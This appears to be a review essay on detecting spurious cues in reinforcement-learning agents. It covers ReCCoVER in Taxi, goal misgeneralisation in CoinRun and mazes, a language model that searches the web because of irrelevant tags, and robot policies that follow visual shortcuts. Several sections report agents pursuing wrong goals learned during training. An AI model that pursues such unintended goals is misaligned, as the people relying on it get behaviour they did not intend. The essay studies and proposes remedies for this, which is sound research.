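The paper acknowledges most of this and describes several stages of the method as simplified or manual. Planned work includes automating the checking of critical states and the search for problem regions, reducing the number of feature subsets that the network has to learn, and testing the method on larger problems. If this succeeds, the paper suggests using the method to check knowledge before transferring it to a new task, or to help correct a policy, with or without a person involved.

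They also argue that earlier methods detect a spurious correlation only after an agent's performance has dropped in a setting where the correlation no longer holds, whereas ReCCoVER tests for it before deployment. They add that ReCCoVER can recommend different features in different states, while de Haan and colleagues assume that the same features matter throughout an episode. The Taxi experiment supports both points to some extent, though ignoring the descriptor in every state would have been enough to repair the policy.

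### Looking for a second study

By 2023, Gajcin had moved on from this work in Taxi to counterfactual explanations, which show how a situation would have to differ for the agent to choose another action. *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes ReCCoVER as part of an earlier stage of her doctoral research. Her thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tests new methods in five environments, none of which is Taxi.

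In later work, she argues that two states can have similar features and still be many actions apart, so she looks for alternatives that the agent could reach. ReCCoVER changes a feature without checking whether the agent could get from the original state to the new one. This does little harm when the researchers change the destination at drop-off, because the new state is an ordinary part of some other trip.

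Fifteen searches found no other study from 2023 to 2026 that adds a false cue to Taxi or breaks one, but the searches were not exhaustive and may have missed one. Researchers have changed other things in Taxi. For example, Ruggeri and colleagues added fuel and traffic, and Elashkin and Grumberg varied the task's own features. If those features had included a descriptor, Elashkin and Grumberg's program could have shown a policy that keeps its action when the destination changes but switches when the descriptor changes.

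However, their program counts every switch between actions, including harmless ones. In one of their examples, the taxi and the passenger are in the same places as in PolicyExplainer's example, so driving south and driving west are equally good. The trained policy drives south, and the program collected 125 connected states in which it drives south. Another optimal policy could have produced a completely different set.

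The newest of these studies, *D'BEAST* (2026), intervenes on the agent's training data. It explains why an agent avoids an action by pointing to bad experiences in its training log, such as illegal pickups and drop-offs in Taxi. To test an explanation, the researchers remove those experiences and check whether the agent now chooses the action it had avoided. They also remove the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, but it doesn't involve a false cue.

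Researchers have also planted false cues in other small tasks. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) adds a light to a traffic grid, and *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds misleading features to a task with a cart. Only one study uses Taxi this way, and its researchers planted both the cue and the policy's reliance on it. The study shows that such a test is possible, but not that it is a common use of the benchmark.

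## Whether results from Taxi hold for larger agents

Gajcin and Dusparic knew which cue to test because they had added it themselves, and they could change it because Taxi stores it as a separate feature. Agents that play video games from the screen or answer questions with a search engine do not receive their input as a list of separate features. The Taxi result's relevance to them depends on whether agents take shortcuts when the right cue is also available, how reliable a false cue has to be before agents rely on it, and whether researchers can still change the cue without changing the task. Experiments outside Taxi offer some evidence on all three questions.

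### Shortcuts that nobody forced

The best-known evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, so running to the right works as well as going to the coin in every level, although the designers weren't trying to create a shortcut.

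Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of the two an agent learns. They used PPO to train neural networks on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with only pixels as input. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but could be anywhere the character could reach during the test. The agent still dodged the obstacles in the test, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

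Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it pursues the wrong goal. A taxi that drives efficiently to the landmark that matches its descriptor would fit the definition. But the confused policy in Taxi had to use the descriptor because the destination it saw was noise, whereas the CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin even though it could see it throughout training.

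The coin had some effect on the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a character would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible, and the agent touched it more often than that.

They expect an agent to learn a false goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one. In CoinRun, running right doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. In Taxi, if a network receives the destination and the descriptor as two plain numbers, neither is obviously easier to learn to use, so the CoinRun result doesn't show which one an agent with access to both would use.

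#### Naming the cue

Because the agent saw only pixels, the researchers also had to guess which rule it was following. Its behaviour fitted both "run to the right" and "go to the wall". To test which was correct, they let the character pass through the end wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the coin's visibility had no discernible effect on them. The actions and the value estimates therefore followed different wrong cues. ReCCoVER uses values to select the states it checks, so with PPO it might look for faults in the wrong states. The DQN in the Taxi experiment picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its actions and values can't follow different cues.

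Another experiment used a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only chests bring a reward. The researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue a sub-goal for its own sake. A Taxi agent might similarly learn to pursue pickups for their own sake, but this would be hard to detect because each episode has only one passenger.

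#### What later experiments added

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun result and found that a modest change to training prevented it. When they spread the coins evenly over the last 20 per cent of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly after it trained on the usual levels and then continued to learn on the test levels without reward information. That agent still needed to see levels with the coin somewhere else.

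Theory supports the general point but doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, the agent may end up with the wrong one. For the same reason, the return in Taxi isn't enough to determine which cue a policy follows.

It is harder to predict which goal an agent will learn. In one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had more influence than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually had more influence than colour in their mazes. Both groups used PPO to train convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Knowing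 that both cues fit the training data is therefore not enough to predict which one an agent will follow.

Brown and Young also trained agents to seek one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a new policy for Taxi, so their repair doesn't show that further training would have fixed the old one.

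### How reliable the cue must be

In Taxi, a false cue has to be right almost every time to be worth following, because a taxi that never recovers from a wrong turn loses about 208 points. In many larger tasks, an agent loses much less by following a false cue.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is more useful. The model earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

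The researchers then attached a tag to every factual question. One tag looked like an entry number from a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third told the model to put its answer between markers. None of them affected whether a question needed a search. After training, the researchers gave the model maths problems with and without the tag and measured the difference in how often it searched:

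$$\Delta = \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid \text{question},\ \text{tag}) - \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid \text{question})$$

This is the same intervention as changing the passenger descriptor while keeping the destination. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model had not trained on, the web-index tag raised the search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. For models trained without tags, adding one changed the search rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

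The fault hardly affected the model's accuracy, because a model can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The model solved 83.0 per cent of the problems with the web-index tag and 84.4 per cent without it. In Taxi, by contrast, an agent that delivers its passenger to the wrong landmark fails the task.

#### A threshold near 80 per cent

Yang and colleagues varied the reliability of one tag, the instruction about answer markers. The first column gives the share of tagged training questions that were paired with the search tool. The other columns give the increase in searches, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

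| Reliability of the tag | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect almost disappears between 80 and 70 per cent, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers leave open whether other tags or longer training would give the same threshold. Nor does 80 per cent mean the same thing in Taxi, because an uninformative descriptor would be right only a quarter of the time with four equally likely destinations, whereas an uninformative tag is right half the time with two kinds of question.

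A needless search barely lowers the reward, which helps explain why the model kept following a tag that was wrong one time in five. But that doesn't explain why it stopped following the tag so abruptly at 70 per cent.

Grid mazes give different thresholds. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a version of the keys-and-chests task, but only about 1 per cent when the false cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels.

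Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove why rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a false goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the best possible average. If the false goal fails in no more than a share ε of the training levels, a policy that always pursues it can still count as good enough. In Taxi, mistakes lose many more points, so the exceptions must be rarer for such a policy to pass. If training gets within 1 point of the best average, a policy that loses 208 points per mistake can pass only if the cue is wrong on fewer than about one trip in 208.

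Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. For a mouse that always runs to the corner, those levels are the mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. When 1 per cent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all the methods they tested taught the mouse to go to the cheese, while standard training did not.

#### Skill, meaning and a reward for each decision

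The tool-using model did not learn every shortcut available to it. When the researchers attached tags suggesting Python to the maths problems, the model did not start using Python for factual questions to a comparable extent. During training, its accuracy had risen from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but had barely changed in maths. Yang and colleagues infer that a model has to become good at using a tool before it can link a false cue to it. This agrees with the distinction in Taxi between a shortcut and a weak policy, but the evidence comes from one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, and the two differ in other ways.

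The meaning of the tag also seems to matter. Python tags attached to the factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. A language model's training text includes web indexes and Python code, so some tags may be easier to link to a tool than others. A passenger descriptor is just a number to a network trained from scratch, so Taxi can't reproduce this effect.

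To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that it judged unnecessary:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

The tags then changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy in maths did not fall. But the published results for this reward cover only maths problems, where the model hardly needs to search, so they don't show whether it still searched when a factual question required it.

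In Taxi, the equivalent would be a penalty for every move away from the destination. A researcher could calculate that penalty from the map, but with a language model they have to trust the judge's assessment.

### Separating the cue from the task on a robot

Taxi makes it easy to change the destination and leave the descriptor alone. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, did the same with robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and control a robot's arms. They trained each policy on two tasks, with a different visual cue for each. If T stands for the task and Z for the cue, the policy saw only the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B) in training. The test crossed them:

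$$(T_A, Z_B), \qquad (T_B, Z_A)$$

The researchers define the shortcut rate as the percentage of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. In their main simulation, the cue was the camera's viewpoint and each task involved a bowl in a different place. An episode counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the correct one.

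They then applied a remedy called task scrubbing. The table gives averages over three training runs, in per cent, before and after it.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success on crossed pairs | Success on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |

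The shortcut rate is worth reporting separately because agents can fail for other reasons. Before the remedy, SmolVLA failed in 90 per cent of crossed episodes but never attempted the task that matched the cue, so someone who looked only at its success rate might have wrongly blamed a shortcut. After the remedy, π0 no longer followed the viewpoint but still failed in about half the crossed episodes for other reasons.

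The policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether they took the shortcut. SmolVLA-V1 is built on a different vision-language model from SmolVLA, and that difference was enough to raise the shortcut rate from 0 to 45 per cent. The Taxi experiment tested only one kind of network, and another might have responded differently to the same descriptor.

#### How task scrubbing works

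During training, an additional classifier tries to guess the task from the policy's visual features. The visual part of the policy learns to make this guess harder, while the classifier learns to make it better. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where w sets the strength of the classifier's signal, and the program reverses that signal before it reaches the visual part. As the visual features keep changing, the written instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task.

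After training, a simple classifier could still recover the task from the network's visual features, but the policies mostly no longer acted on that cue. Finding a cue inside a network is therefore not evidence that the policy follows it.

The remedy was less reliable for π0.5. It worked in two of the three training runs, but the shortcut rate stayed near 90 per cent in the other. The researchers also chose w for each policy partly by its performance on crossed pairs, using a single run. This tuning required them to know the cue and be able to vary it, and they say that choosing w from the training pairs alone remains an open problem.

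#### Other cues and a physical robot

In a second simulation, the background colour indicated whether the robot should place a cube on the left or the right. Four of the five policies had a shortcut rate of 100 per cent before task scrubbing. Afterwards, the rate was zero for three of them and 39 per cent for π0.5, whose success on the training pairs fell from 97 to 57 per cent.

The researchers also tested two policies on a physical robot that moved a cup. When only the colour of the cup matched the task, SmolVLA-V1 had a shortcut rate of 17.5 per cent. When they added a blue towel to the background of one task, the rate rose to 100 per cent, and task scrubbing reduced it to zero. Each condition used only one trained policy, but the result suggests that researchers may learn little from a method that detects one cue about how the same policy responds to a more conspicuous one.

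Crossing tasks and cues therefore works with camera images and language. But the researchers had only two tasks and knew the cue in each experiment. With n tasks and a matching cue for each, the number of crossed pairs is n² − n. Taxi has only 12, for four destinations and four matching descriptors, while ten tasks would have 90. Every additional suspected cue requires its own set of pairs.

### The case for a small test

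In a small task, researchers can tell whether a method is wrong or just lacks good information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents in two ways, once with the exact best return for each maze, calculated from the map, and once with an estimate from the agent's own experience. In the keys-and-chests task, their most flexible method did worse than standard training when it used estimates. When it used exact returns, the agent learned the right goal at every positive share of exceptions they tested. The poor result therefore came from the estimates rather than the method, which would have been hard to establish in a task where nobody could calculate the best return.

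Langosco and colleagues similarly used a 20-by-20 grid to check their definition of goal misgeneralisation. They compared how probable a route would be for an agent that seeks a goal with how probable it would be for a device that reacts to its surroundings without a goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the wrong goal came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 0.07 for the route of a policy that got lost. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

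Repeating an experiment also takes much less computation in Taxi. Brown and Young trained 298 agents and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, for a total of more than 8 million test episodes. Each CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, and Yang and colleagues trained only one model for each condition. Three runs for π0.5 are too few to tell whether task scrubbing fails a third of the time or the bad run was unusual. In Taxi, researchers could do hundreds of runs to find out how often the method fails for a Taxi agent.

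Gerigk and colleagues found a partial substitute for repeated trials with robots. They compare the policy's internal state h on a crossed pair with its average states c for the two training pairs:

$$m = \frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

A positive value means that the state is closer to the one that shares the cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint, this value had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Measuring it requires crossed pairs but no robot movements. It would be easy to find out when such a measure fails in Taxi, because a researcher can run every trip and check.

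### The case against a small test

Taxi has a short list of features, so researchers don't have to find them first. But each image in Brown and Young's mazes consists of 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), and no single number represents a shape, so changing them one by one would reveal little. In CoinRun, the researchers had to think of the wall as a possible cue before they could test it, and ReCCoVER has no step that would suggest such a cue.

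Every delivery in Taxi ends with a drop-off, which also makes it a natural point to look for a mistake. In the tool and robot studies, the tool call and the closing of the gripper are similar events. In CoinRun, the character keeps running and no event marks when it stops seeking the coin, so ReCCoVER's short test from each critical state would be harder to apply there.

Measurements also do not carry over easily from one task to another. The thresholds for exceptions ranged from about 1 to 10 per cent within a single study of grid mazes, and the tool-using model kept its shortcut with 20 per cent exceptions. The preference between colour and shape reversed between two sets of mazes. There is little reason to expect a threshold from Taxi to hold for a language model that learned a meaning for the cue in earlier training.

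Brown and Young defend their "deliberately controlled toy setting" as a place to develop a theory before applying it to larger systems. They fitted their model of how goals develop only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A small setting can therefore support predictions about cases outside the original data. But the agents all had the same design and were trained in the same kind of maze, with one training run each. Brown and Young list other networks, learning methods and tasks as future work.

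Some of Taxi's limitations are not due to its small size. A researcher could show the agent a picture of the grid, with the passenger's coat colour as the false cue, and still calculate every correct route from the map. The agent would have to find the destination and the coat in the image, and a detection method could start from the pixels instead of a list of features. Such a test would still not cover the knowledge a language model has before it is trained on the task.
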